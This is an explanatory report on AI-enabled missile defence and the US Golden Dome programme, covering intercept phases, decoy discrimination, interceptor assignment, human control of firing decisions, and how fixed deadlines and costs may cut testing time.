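# AI-enabled missile defence and the pressure to field it before it is adequately tested

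## What is missile defence, and what is being built now?

Missile defence is the effort to detect attacking missiles and destroy them before they hit. A defence consists of sensors, which find and follow the missile; interceptors, which destroy it; and command and control, which is the people, networks and software that turn sensor data into a decision to fire. The US Congress has argued about such systems since the 1950s, but AI-enabled software is a newer part of them. This software has learned part of its behaviour from data, whereas older automation follows rules that people wrote in advance. Collins (2026), the director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told a House subcommittee in April that his agency is building artificial intelligence and machine learning into its whole network of sensors and weapons.

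No government can try out a shield against nuclear missiles under the conditions it is meant for, short of a nuclear attack. Confidence in the shield has to come from tests, particularly operational tests, in which ordinary military users run the system under realistic conditions to learn whether it would work in war. The largest programme now under way, the American Golden Dome, has a political deadline. President Donald Trump has said that it "should be fully operational before the end of my term", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

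### One missile, three phases

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to reach the United States from Russia, China or North Korea. Its flight has three phases (boost, midcourse and terminal), and the chance of intercepting it differs a good deal between them.

A missile's engines burn during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes. The missile is then a single large, hot object that an infrared satellite can easily detect, and it has not yet released its warheads or any decoys, so one hit can deal with everything on board. Launch sites deep inside Russia or China are beyond the reach of interceptors on ships or on the ground, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit. Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?* cites a March 2025 report by the American Physical Society, according to which the defence fails unless it detects the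 launch with confidence within 45 seconds and works out the trajectory within another 20. On those figures, roughly two to four minutes remain for both the decision to fire and the interceptor's flight.

A space-based defence also needs a very large number of interceptors, because at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the planet. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, analysed an illustrative system with 7,800 interceptors in orbit. It could engage only ten targets at once, or one for every 780 interceptors, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. To reach their targets in time, the interceptors must orbit at only 300 to 500 kilometres, where air drag is high and satellites last about five years, as SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors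 Biggest Cost* explains.

After the engines burn out, the missile releases its payload, and everything coasts through space for about twenty minutes. This midcourse phase gives the defender the most time, perhaps enough for a second shot if the first misses. Decoys also work best in this phase, because in a vacuum a light balloon travels at the same speed and along the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender has to tell real warheads from decoys and debris by subtler signs, such as how each object spins, reflects radar or gives off heat. This task is called discrimination. The main American defence against ICBMs, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, works in this phase and has interceptors in Alaska and California. A 2012 National Academies report described its shortcomings.

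The terminal phase is the last minute or so, when the warheads come back into the atmosphere. Air resistance strips away the light decoys, which makes the warheads much easier to pick out, but they are moving at several kilometres a second and a battery can protect only the area around it. The US Army's Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) is designed for short-, medium- and intermediate-range missiles and reportedly defends targets at ranges of 150 to 200 kilometres. The Army has eight THAAD batteries and no plans for more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* (2026), so THAAD cannot cover a continent.

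Since every phase has its own weakness, designers stack defences in layers, so that a later layer can catch what an earlier one missed. If each of three layers stops four missiles in five, and the layers fail independently, fewer than one missile in a hundred gets through. But layers that rely on the same satellites, network or software can fail together, in which case this calculation greatly overstates the protection they provide.

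### Ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles

Once its engines stop, an ordinary ballistic missile follows a path that a computer can predict, because little except gravity acts on it until it re-enters the atmosphere. This makes interception possible, because the interceptor can fly to where the target will be.

A cruise missile is like a small pilotless aircraft. It flies under power the whole way, usually far more slowly than a ballistic missile, but so close to the ground that the curve of the Earth hides it from distant radar, which leaves the defender little warning. The Congressional Research Service names one region with a standing defence against cruise missiles, the area around Washington, where short- and medium-range air defences and crewed aircraft stand ready.

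A rocket carries a hypersonic glide vehicle up, then the vehicle separates and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. It flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars detect it later, and it turns in flight, so defenders cannot calculate its path far ahead. Guetlein (2026), the general in charge of Golden Dome, told a Senate subcommittee in April that Russia has fielded a glide vehicle, the Avangard, on ICBMs and that China has fielded the shorter-range DF-17. He added that China has tested a fractional orbital bombardment system, a weapon that enters orbit for part of a circuit and can come down from an unexpected direction. Collins told the House that defenders must assume every threat missile can manoeuvre in every phase of flight. If he is right, even ballistic missiles are losing some of the predictability that interception depends on.

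The United States already has many missile defence sensors. Infrared satellites detect launches, large early-warning radars pick up the missile in flight, and a newer radar in Alaska, the Long Range Discrimination Radar, tracks objects in midcourse and helps identify which are warheads. According to Collins, two demonstration satellites launched by the Missile Defense Agency have shown that they can track hypersonic weapons from orbit precisely enough to guide an intercept. Command software called C2BMC connects these systems. During the Iranian attacks in the Middle East, it let American and Israeli batteries use data from other sensors to fire at missiles beyond the range of their own radars. However, a battery firing on remote data relies on the network having identified the right object.

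### How the aim widened

For most of the missile age, the United States did not try to stop a large nuclear attack. The Johnson and Nixon administrations concluded that a defence against a full Soviet strike was infeasible, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted such defences on both sides. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) explains this approach in terms of strategic stability, in which nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to enlarge their arsenals. President Ronald Reagan broke with this approach in 1983, when he proposed intercepting Soviet missiles from space, but the United States never fielded his system.

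The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and built a much smaller homeland defence. Over the next two decades, this defence was meant to stop a handful of missiles from a state such as North Korea or Iran, or an accidental launch, while the threat of nuclear retaliation was meant to deter Russia and China. The Pentagon's 2019 and 2022 missile defence reviews kept this division. Federal law still did too in September 2025, but both houses of Congress had bills before them to change it.

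Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14186*, abandoned the division. The order, which he signed on 27 January 2025 under the title "The Iron Dome for America", made it US policy to defend citizens and critical infrastructure against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland". It gave the Secretary of Defense 60 days to submit a design for defence against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". No country appears in the text by name, but Guetlein identified the near-peer competitors to the Senate as China and Russia. Among the eight things for which Trump required plans were:

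- space-based interceptors able to hit missiles in the boost phase;
- terminal-phase interceptors against a "countervalue" attack, which means an attack on cities and other civilian targets;
- faster deployment of the satellites that track hypersonic and ballistic missiles;
- means of defeating missiles before launch;
- "non-kinetic" weapons, a category that includes electronic warfare and cyber attack.

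In the order, Trump also promised to guarantee America's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. So he wanted both deterrence and defence, a more ambitious position than either the treaty-era policy or the limited defence that followed it.

The new task is harder because Russia and China have large arsenals, whereas a small attacker may have only a few missiles with simple decoys. Guetlein told the Senate that China alone is building hundreds of new solid-fuelled ICBMs. He also said adversaries are adding decoys and pursuing missiles that carry several warheads to different targets, so one missile missed in the boost phase can become many objects in midcourse. A system that copes well with the old threat could do badly against the new one, and a successful test against a single target would not reveal that weakness.

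### Golden Dome, as far as it is public

The Pentagon describes Golden Dome as a "system of systems", in which existing and new weapons are to work together through shared command and control. Army air defence units currently come in packages, each with its own sensor, interceptor and control post. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who heads the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, told reporters in October 2026 that he expects Golden Dome to break up those packages and permit "any sensor, best shooter, right C2 [command and control]" (Military Times, *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape*, 2026). If his description is right, what is new about Golden Dome, at least at first, is mostly the software and the connections between systems.

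The layers are known only in outline. Scientific American reported that slides from an industry meeting in August 2025 showed a space layer, existing regional systems such as THAAD, and a further layer around high-value sites. The Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* describes CBO's more detailed version, which has one layer of interceptors in space, two covering wide areas from the surface and one defending regional sectors. This version is CBO's reading of what the executive order would require, and people who quote it as the Pentagon's design are mistaken.

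On 17 September 2026 Guetlein gave the first public account of the Pentagon's plan. The first stage, due by 2028, is to connect existing systems to defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", a phrase quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off before they can order a response. The second stage, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, and new sensors and communications. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the stages are called Epic 1 and Epic 2.

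The first stage of Golden Dome is much narrower than what the order calls for. It covers the old mission of defending against rogue states and adds the protection of leaders from an attack that could well come from Russia or China. It would not shield American cities from a large strike, so a declaration in 2028 that Golden Dome is operational would not mean that cities had that protection.

Space-based interceptors remain the least settled part. In April 2026 Guetlein told Congress that they might not be in the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). In August he announced that twelve contractors had passed the first of four milestones in a prize competition for them. That milestone covered designs and ground tests of components.

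Several offices share responsibility for Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force runs the Office of Golden Dome for America and reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, an unusually short chain for a weapons programme. US Northern Command, which defends the homeland, set up Joint Task Force Gold in January 2026, with about a hundred people working out how to operate the system. The Space Force is developing the space-based interceptors. The Missile Defense Agency leads engineering, integration and testing across the whole architecture, and is also buying many of the component systems. The agency will therefore test a design it is helping to build, which is normal while engineers are still looking for faults but does not provide an independent assessment.

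Much else about Golden Dome is secret. In August 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth barred officials from discussing it at the main annual missile defence conference, and the Pentagon has never published the design that the executive order called for. As of late 2025, the Pentagon also had not disclosed what fraction of incoming missiles the system should stop, and without that figure outsiders cannot tell what test result would count as a pass. Guetlein announced a first operational site in August 2026, at Fort Story in Virginia, but did not say which weapons would go there or how many sites would follow.

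CBO's director for national security analysis said in August 2026 that the Pentagon had refused his office's requests for briefings. Guetlein has dismissed outside cost estimates, saying the people who made them do not understand the architecture. CBO's estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years is far above his $185 billion through 2035. Keeping a defence's exact weaknesses secret is reasonable, because an attacker would exploit them, but it is much harder to justify withholding the overall design from Congress's own analysts.

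### Other countries

Israel has the most heavily used missile defence in the world. Its Arrow, David's Sling and Iron Dome systems defend against threats ranging from long-range ballistic missiles to short-range rockets, and the United States has also funded a laser weapon, Iron Beam. Israeli defences reportedly stopped about 85 per cent of the ballistic missiles and drones in Iran's attacks of June 2025. David Wright, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in a paper that Golden Dome is unlikely to match that rate. Scientific American, reporting his argument, explains that Israel was protecting an area about the size of New Jersey from one adversary, whose conventional medium-range missiles carried few useful countermeasures.

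Japan is developing an interceptor for hypersonic gliders with the United States and is building two ships with American missile defence equipment. Saudi Arabia operates three THAAD batteries and is due to receive four more by 2028. Turkey has a national air defence project called Steel Dome. In Europe, NATO runs a ballistic missile defence programme with expertise from the Missile Defense Agency. Russia has defences to protect its nuclear forces.

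## What does AI do in a missile defence system, and what is left to people?

Missile defences as different as Iron Dome and the Ground-based Midcourse Defense follow much the same sequence. Sensors detect a launch and track the missile, software sorts threats from harmless objects and assigns interceptors to the threats, and a person or a computer authorises the shot. The defenders then have to judge whether it worked. Rule-based software has done most of this for decades, and the newer plan is to add machine learning.

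Software that follows written rules is easier to predict than a learned model, because an engineer can, at least in principle, read a rule and work out its result for a given input. A learned model gets its behaviour from examples, so its reliability depends on how closely a real attack resembles them, and nobody has examples of a large nuclear attack. The Pentagon has revealed little about where it will use learned models. Defense One (2025) reported that officials raised the idea of AI-enabled fire control with industry in August 2025 but gave no details of what it would mean in practice.

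### Detecting and tracking the missile

A missile launch appears as a bright spot to an infrared satellite. Conventional software checks whether the spot is bright enough, is moving, and accelerates like a known type of rocket. These checks rule out most forest fires, gas flares and glints of sunlight. A learned model might recognise a launch from a fainter signal or identify the type of missile sooner. According to *The AI Challenge*, an analysis by the defence market research firm Forecast International, the model would also need to attach a confidence rating to its results and run on hardware fast enough to keep up, possibly on board the satellite. Defense One reports that target warning already has some AI elements. Without performance figures, an outsider cannot tell whether they work better than the older software.

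Tracking relies on the Kalman filter, which engineers have used since the 1960s. The filter uses the laws of motion to predict an object's next position, then corrects that estimate part of the way towards the sensor's next measurement. It tracks a coasting ballistic missile very well, but it does less well with a glide vehicle, which can turn just after the filter has made its prediction. A machine-learning model might help by learning typical manoeuvres, if its training data include enough of them.

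The software also has to combine data from many sensors, a step called sensor fusion. If two radars report slightly different positions, the software must work out whether they have found one missile or two. The defence wastes interceptors on a missile that does not exist if the software mistakes one missile for two, and lets a missile through without firing at it if the software mistakes two for one. Forecast International reports that researchers, including some at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, are experimenting with machine learning that converts data from different sensors into a common format that people can use.

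Shared tracking has already worked in combat. During the Iranian attacks, American and Israeli batteries fired using data from other sensors. This is good evidence for connecting sensors, but it does not show that a machine-learning model would connect them better than the existing software.

### Telling warheads from decoys

Discrimination, or telling warheads from decoys, is probably the step where machine learning could help most but has been demonstrated least. Conventional software compares sensor measurements of each object with stored values for warheads and decoys. A light balloon, for example, cools faster than a heavy warhead and may wobble differently. A learned model could look for combinations of such signs, across several sensors at once, that engineers had not specified. Osborn, in *Pentagon Says Golden Dome -- "Generational Investment" -- Takes Flight*, expects AI to distinguish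 targets from decoys by checking sensor data against a vast database. This is a hope, however, and he cites no test in which AI has done it.

The obvious obstacle is training data. Forecast International's analysts doubt that enough of the right kinds exists, even in classified form. Developers can generate synthetic data instead, but models trained on it tend to fail when conditions differ from those the data's designers imagined. In missile defence an adversary chooses the conditions, so a model trained to recognise every decoy that American sensors have ever observed might still encounter a new one on the day of the attack.

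A better algorithm cannot distinguish a warhead from decoys if the sensors record no difference between them. For example, an attacker can put the warhead inside a balloon and release a dozen empty balloons beside it, all heated to the same temperature. If the balloons look alike to every sensor, the defender needs a different kind of sensor or many more interceptors.

In early 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies for sensors that could tell lethal payloads from debris and countermeasures, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*. It wanted prototypes ready for the laboratory six to eight months after the contract award and in orbit within one to two years. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* reports that a study group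 of the American Physical Society, the main US organisation of physicists, concluded that for the next 15 years midcourse defence would not be reliable against anything beyond the simplest attacks, by a few unsophisticated missiles.

Layered defence can make discrimination harder. If a boost-phase interceptor destroys the rocket but not the warhead, the warhead may continue in a cloud of debris, tumbling in a way the midcourse layer's designers did not anticipate. The physicists raise this problem for the sensors on existing interceptors. It probably also affects a learned model, unless its training data included debris from successful intercepts.

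### Matching interceptors to targets

After deciding which objects are threats, the defence has to share out a limited number of interceptors among them. Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In its simplest form, each threat i would cause damage Vᵢ if it got through, each interceptor destroys its target with probability p, and the defender chooses how many interceptors xᵢ to send at each threat. If the shots succeed or fail independently, a threat survives all of them with probability (1 − p) raised to the power xᵢ. The defender therefore tries to minimise the expected loss, which is the average damage over many such attacks:

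Σ Vᵢ(1 − p)^xᵢ

Suppose two warheads are coming, one worth 10 and the other 4, and the defender has three interceptors, each with a 0.6 chance of success.

| Interceptors on first warhead | Interceptors on second warhead | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.64 + 4.00 = 4.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.60 + 1.60 = 3.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.00 + 0.64 = 4.64 |

The best choice is to fire two interceptors at the first warhead and one at the second. Firing the third interceptor at the second warhead reduces the expected loss by 2.4, while firing it at the first would reduce the loss by only 0.96, because two shots would probably have destroyed that warhead already.

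If the second object is instead a decoy that the software fails to recognise, the software still sends one interceptor at it, and the real expected loss is 1.6, all of it from the first warhead. With correct discrimination, all three interceptors would have gone to the real warhead and the expected loss would have been 0.64. The assignment software calculated correctly in both cases, but one wrong label made the expected loss two and a half times as large. The opposite mistake also increases the loss. If the second object is a real warhead and the software labels it a decoy, all three interceptors go to the first warhead and the expected loss is 4.64 instead of 3.2.

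Discrimination software will usually report a probability rather than a firm answer, so the accuracy of that probability matters. In this example, the third interceptor should go to the second object only if the chance that it is a warhead exceeds 0.4. A model that reports 0.5 for objects that are warheads only one time in five will misdirect that interceptor every time. A test of the assignment software alone, using correctly labelled targets, would miss this fault.

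Rule-based programs can already assign a few interceptors to a few targets quickly. If interceptors differ in range and in their chance of hitting each target, though, the number of possible assignments grows explosively, and no known method guarantees finding the best one quickly in every large case, so engineers use approximations. Machine learning might find better approximations, or find them sooner. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, argue in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026) that the system will have so many assignments to consider, and so little time, that nobody will be able to decide on each shot.

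Officials still have to set some of the numbers before an attack, such as whether a city should count for 10 and an airbase for 4, or how many interceptors to hold back for a second wave. No algorithm can work these out from radar data. Anyone who wants to know what the software will protect has to ask what these values are. The first stage of Golden Dome is supposed to stop a strike on the country's leaders, so officials will presumably give command centres a high value.

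### How many seconds remain for a person

The time people have to authorise a shot depends mostly on the phase of the missile's flight. In a small attack, midcourse is long enough for an officer to examine a display, question a colleague and approve a shot, but the terminal phase is far too short for that.

The boost phase is harder still, because the interceptor may have a long way to fly. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) works out the timing for two North Korean ICBMs. The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for nearly five minutes, and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for a little under three. The figures below are in seconds, and the last two rows are calculated by subtraction.

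| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 after launch | 30 after launch |
| Earliest useful moment to fire | 65 after launch | 45 after launch |
| Latest intercept that protects the continental US | 260 after launch | 145 after launch |
| Time left for the decision and the interceptor's flight | 195 | 100 |
| Flight time left if the decision takes 30 seconds | 165 | 70 |

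In the physicists' basic case, the interceptor launches at the earliest useful moment, which leaves no time for a human decision. They also calculated that allowing 30 seconds for a decision would require a space-based system to have at least 500 orbiting interceptors instead of 400 to stop one Hwasong-15, and at least 3,600 instead of 1,600 to stop one Hwasong-18. Stopping ten Hwasong-18s fired together would require about 36,000 instead of about 16,000. These totals are optimistic because they leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended, which allows slightly later intercepts than the table does.

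A thirty-second delay matters so much because an interceptor with less time to fly cannot reach as far, and the area it covers shrinks roughly with the square of its reach. A fast-burning missile leaves little flight time to begin with, so the same delay removes a larger share of it. A government could give a person time to think, but against solid-fuelled missiles it would have to more than double its constellation.

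In both American Physical Society studies, from 2003 and 2025, "decision time" includes time for the defence to check whether the object is an ICBM, some other missile or a deliberate deception, and whether its own equipment is working properly. Software could do some of this checking, but it would still need time to gather data. An earlier National Academies study found that firing before the times in the table was counterproductive. Until then, the sensors have not tracked the missile for long enough to predict where it is going, and a faster computer would not by itself change that.

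The physicists acknowledge that machine learning and better sensors might produce a trajectory sooner, but they call the improvement "as-yet-unquantified". If it comes, the government will have to choose between giving the extra seconds to a person and keeping the decision automatic so it can buy fewer interceptors. The second option will be tempting because CBO puts the cost of a full system at $1.2 trillion.

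### In the loop and on the loop

Militaries have dealt with short warning times for decades by making some decisions in advance. The US Army's Patriot, which entered service in the 1980s, has a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must order each engagement (a human "in the loop"). It also has an automatic mode in which the computer engages any target that meets set criteria unless the operator stops it (a human "on the loop").

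The Navy's Aegis system, which runs the air defences of American destroyers, gives the crew finer control. Before a fight, the crew enters rules, such as to engage any object that comes within a certain range at a certain speed and has not identified itself as friendly. When an object matches a rule, the system either recommends engaging it or begins a launch that the crew can still halt, depending on the setting. The rules can be elaborate, but they are written by people and can be read by them.

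Iron Dome's software calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. A soldier usually approves the launch against the others, so Iron Dome is normally a human-in-the-loop system. But the software has already selected the rockets the soldier considers, and the soldier has only seconds to disagree. The formal label is therefore a poor guide to how much a person contributes. An operator with time and a separate source of information can correct a mistake, but one who sees only the software's conclusion can do little except trust it or refuse. Patriot and Aegis crews have both shot down aircraft by mistake.

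None of these automatic modes needs machine learning, so a military can have full automation without AI. It can also use AI and leave the decision to fire to people. For example, in a two-week US Department of the Air Force experiment that the U.S. Space Force (2026) described in September, AI handled the heavy data processing and human operators made the decisions.

In every mode, human control largely ends once the interceptor is launched. Its final section, the kill vehicle, steers itself into the target using its own sensors. In a boost-phase intercept, it would have to find the dim body of the missile beside a bright exhaust plume while the missile accelerates and perhaps manoeuvres. The American Physical Society's physicists count this final homing among the problems for which nobody has yet demonstrated a solution.

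### Judging whether the shot worked

Defenders need to know quickly whether an interceptor has hit, because they may have time to fire another. In the earlier example, firing all three interceptors at once gives an expected loss of 3.2. The defender can reduce this to about 2.6 by firing one at each warhead, checking the results, and sending the third at whatever remains, choosing the more valuable warhead if both survive. This approach works only if the software assesses the first two shots accurately. If it wrongly reports that a warhead has been destroyed, the third interceptor goes to the wrong target or stays on the ground.

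To assess whether an intercept succeeded, conventional software looks for a flash, a spreading cloud of fragments or a sudden change in the object's path. A learned model could in principle use the pattern of fragments to distinguish a hit on the warhead from a hit on the empty rocket stage near it. Training it would require recordings of many hits and near misses against realistic targets, but intercept tests are expensive and each produces only one or a few. Golden Dome officials have said much less in public about this assessment than about tracking and fire control.

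In the boost phase, even defining success is hard. A hit will stop the engine, though perhaps not at once, but the warhead may survive and fall short of its target, possibly in China, Russia, Canada or another part of the United States. The American Physical Society adds that if the warhead explodes when the interceptor strikes, the blast could blind the defence's sensors while other missiles are still climbing. There would rarely be time for a second boost-phase shot, so assessing the hit would mainly serve to warn the midcourse layer about what is coming.

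### What officials plan for Golden Dome

General Guetlein calls Golden Dome's command and control a "glue layer". According to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking organisation for government contractors, it will connect the Missile Defense Agency's C2BMC with the Army's Integrated Battle Command System and an Air Force network called C3BM. General Gregory Guillot, who heads US Northern Command, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that perhaps a dozen or more separate systems must come together on one screen so operators can follow a missile from boost to terminal phase.

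A consortium of companies is writing the software. Six firms formed it themselves in 2025, and the Pentagon later added Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. Each firm has its own contract, but the group decides what to build and which member should build it. The members brief Guetlein every week and can vote out a partner that falls behind, although his chief engineer makes the final decision. Guetlein said in April that the consortium had 11 members, but DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported nine in August.

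A Pentagon spokesperson has named eight of the members: Aalyria, Anduril, Palantir, Scale, Swoop and the three large contractors. Reuters' *Anduril, Palantir developing Golden Dome missile shield's software, source says* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, reports that Anduril and Palantir are developing Golden Dome software together. Peer pressure among partners may well keep the work on schedule, but they can see whether software arrived on time much more easily than whether it would work in an attack.

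The schedule is tight. In January 2026 Guetlein said that the consortium had to deliver its system by the summer and demonstrate it in front of the president, with interceptors to follow in 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. In March he reported that the new network had proved "comparable" to the older Army and Missile Defense Agency systems in a live demonstration, and a larger test followed in June. Matching the older systems is a respectable result for software less than a year old, but it does not show that AI has improved on them.

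Officials have given several reasons for wanting AI. Guetlein wants it to improve aim. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026) records him telling senators that the Pentagon would automate its networked defences and use AI to make sense of more data, "to get a better fire control solution". Marcia Holmes, his deputy director, told a conference in early 2026 that AI would sift data and "rapidly present options to decision-makers", which leaves the choice with people. She also said that greater autonomy would lower running costs by reducing the number of staff. Saving money is a reason to automate even when people have plenty of time to act, so automation could spread beyond the steps where speed requires it.

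Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, goes further. According to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, he has called for an automated network that can detect and respond to threats in milliseconds, to replace isolated systems that depend on decisions made at human speed. A network that only presents options to a commander does not need to respond that fast, so Piper and Holmes may be describing different systems, or different parts of the same one.

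Guetlein was more specific about human control in September 2026. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him as saying that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that, as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". This would be a more gradual version of the choice Patriot crews already make between modes. It sounds sensible for a crisis that builds over days, but a surprise decapitation attack could arrive while the system is still on its peacetime setting. People would then have to approve each shot in the time available, or someone would have to change the setting within minutes of the first warning. In the quoted remarks, Guetlein does not say who would make that change or on what evidence.

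It is also unclear where those people would be based. Golden Dome has three main operations centres, two in Colorado and one in Florida, and Joint Task Force Gold planned to work out their roles at a meeting in late October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*.

### Are people the slow part?

Some people in the defence industry think that human approval will have to be dropped. Patrick Biltgen is a vice president for space AI at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells AI services to the Pentagon. In August 2025 he called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said that some scenarios may require a "full auto mode" (SpaceNews, *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture*, 2025). Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, went further, saying that command and control must be fully autonomous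 (Sherman, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, 2025).

They have a good case where attacks are large or time is very short. An attendee at an industry meeting told Defense One that defenders need AI because they may now face hundreds of missiles at once. No crew could examine hundreds of tracks one by one and approve a separate shot at each. The boost-phase figures also support their case, because taking even 30 seconds to decide makes a solid-fuelled missile much harder to intercept.

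But people are not the weak point everywhere. Midcourse interception leaves many minutes for a decision, and the first stage of Golden Dome mostly connects existing systems. Boost-phase interceptors most need automatic firing, but Guetlein has said they might not be in the final design. Even in the boost phase, much of the delay comes before any person could act, while the sensors are still tracking the missile to determine where it is going, and removing the operator does not shorten that part of the delay.

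Forecast International's analysts argue that AI is poorly suited to missile defence because it does best in "closed" domains, where the model has all the information it needs and an occasional mistake is tolerable. A missile launch is an "open" domain, with incomplete information, very little time and hardly any room for error. Learned models also tend to share weaknesses, which an adversary could study and exploit. The analysts would therefore use AI for some modules in a system that does not rely on those modules' outputs alone, and use other methods for jobs such as calculating trajectories.

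In Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), Lieutenant General Francisco Lozano, who oversees the Army's missile defence purchases, described how the Army plans to automate the work of human operators. It will list the functions that people perform at each terminal, identify the data behind each action, write down how the data should lead to a decision, and then code algorithms to do the same. This is a careful way to automate routine work, but an operator's most valuable contribution may be to notice that something looks wrong, such as an attack that makes no sense or a sensor that has started to malfunction, and it is hard to list all such problems in advance.

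A person can check the software's conclusions only with information that the software has not already filtered. An article in The Space Review proposes that the Pentagon should specify what its AI decision aids, including Golden Dome's, must show about their reasoning. With this information, a midcourse commander who has ten minutes to decide might see that the software had labelled an object a warhead based on data from a single radar. It would be little help to someone with 30 seconds, and no help with a boost-phase system that fires as soon as it can. People influence such a system almost entirely beforehand, when they write its rules, choose its training data and decide whether to switch on its automatic mode.

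## How do money and deadlines speed up deployment?

The Pentagon needs time to write the rules, choose the training data and decide when an automatic mode is safe to use, and Golden Dome's schedule limits that time. A system can reach the field too early even if nobody orders engineers to skip a test. Each extra month of testing costs more than it would in an ordinary programme because the delivery date is fixed, money is already committed and production is under way.

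### A fixed date and a smaller first stage

Trump promised a fully operational Golden Dome before his term ends on 20 January 2029, but the Pentagon has since split the work into stages. Military Times reported in October 2026 that officials hope to field an early version by the end of 2027. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, reports that Guetlein's first stage is due by 2028 and the complete system by 2035, seven years later than originally planned. The president's deadline therefore now applies only to the first stage.

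The 2028 version may contain little that is new. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that it could be the existing interceptor site in Alaska with a few alterations, some Patriot and THAAD batteries, and extra protection for Washington and for US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. This is an informed guess, because Guetlein has not disclosed the 2028 design. An unnamed source told the newspaper that companies know the 2028 version will fall far short of what Trump described, but prefer to talk about the 2035 version because of the huge sums involved.

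Delivering less is a reasonable way to meet a deadline, since the older interceptors at least have a test record. But the software that connects them is new, and a fixed date cuts into its testing the most. Testing comes near the end of a project, so earlier delays use up the time set aside for it. If managers plan nine months of testing and the software arrives six months late, three months remain unless they move the delivery date.

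The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sees signs of this squeeze across the Pentagon. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, reports that several of the largest weapons programmes have postponed intermediate milestones without changing their delivery dates, and GAO questions whether those dates are realistic. Most such programmes deliver late, and the average time to a first capability is now more than 12 years. Golden Dome's managers have less freedom to deliver late, because the president leaves office on a fixed date. If they fall behind, they can reduce the first stage again or test it less.

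### What the cost figures cover

The public figures for Golden Dome differ enormously, mostly because they cover different things.

| Date | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $175 billion | The administration's first estimate for the whole system |
| July 2025 | About $24 billion | Money that Congress granted in a single act |
| March 2026 | $185 billion | Guetlein's revised estimate, through 2035 |
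| May 2026 | Nearly $80 billion | Planned spending in the Golden Dome account over five years |
| May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | CBO's estimate for a notional system over 20 years |

The figures for the grant and the five-year plan come from Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate*. El Cronista reports that Congress had appropriated slightly less, about $22.9 billion, by April 2026.

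CBO's estimate covers about twice as many years as Guetlein's, which explains part of the difference. Spread evenly over those years, CBO's estimate is $60 billion a year and his is about $18.5 billion, so most of the gap remains. CBO had only the wording of the executive order to work from. Guetlein replied that CBO had used outdated costs for existing technology and "did not estimate the architecture that we're building". His spokesperson told Defense One that he hopes to save money with AI and existing technology, but she would not say how.

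David Mosher, CBO's director for national security analysis, largely agrees that the two estimates are for different systems. He told a Senate subcommittee on 29 September 2026 that his office "did not estimate the cost of [the DOD] system at all" and that a smaller system could cost less, MeriTalk reported. CBO has therefore not shown that $185 billion is too low for Guetlein's design, but Guetlein has not shown that this amount would pay for what Trump ordered. At the same hearing, Senator Angus King asked how Congress could judge the cost of Golden Dome without knowing what it would protect.

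Much of the money also depends on later presidents. Together, the $24 billion and the five-year plan leave at least $80 billion of Guetlein's estimate for later years, and part of the five-year money falls after January 2029. Supporters therefore have a reason to field something by 2028, since a later president would find it harder to close a working site than to cancel a plan. Guetlein says the programme will last in some form, whatever its budget or name, because the threat will last.

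### Most of the money came at once

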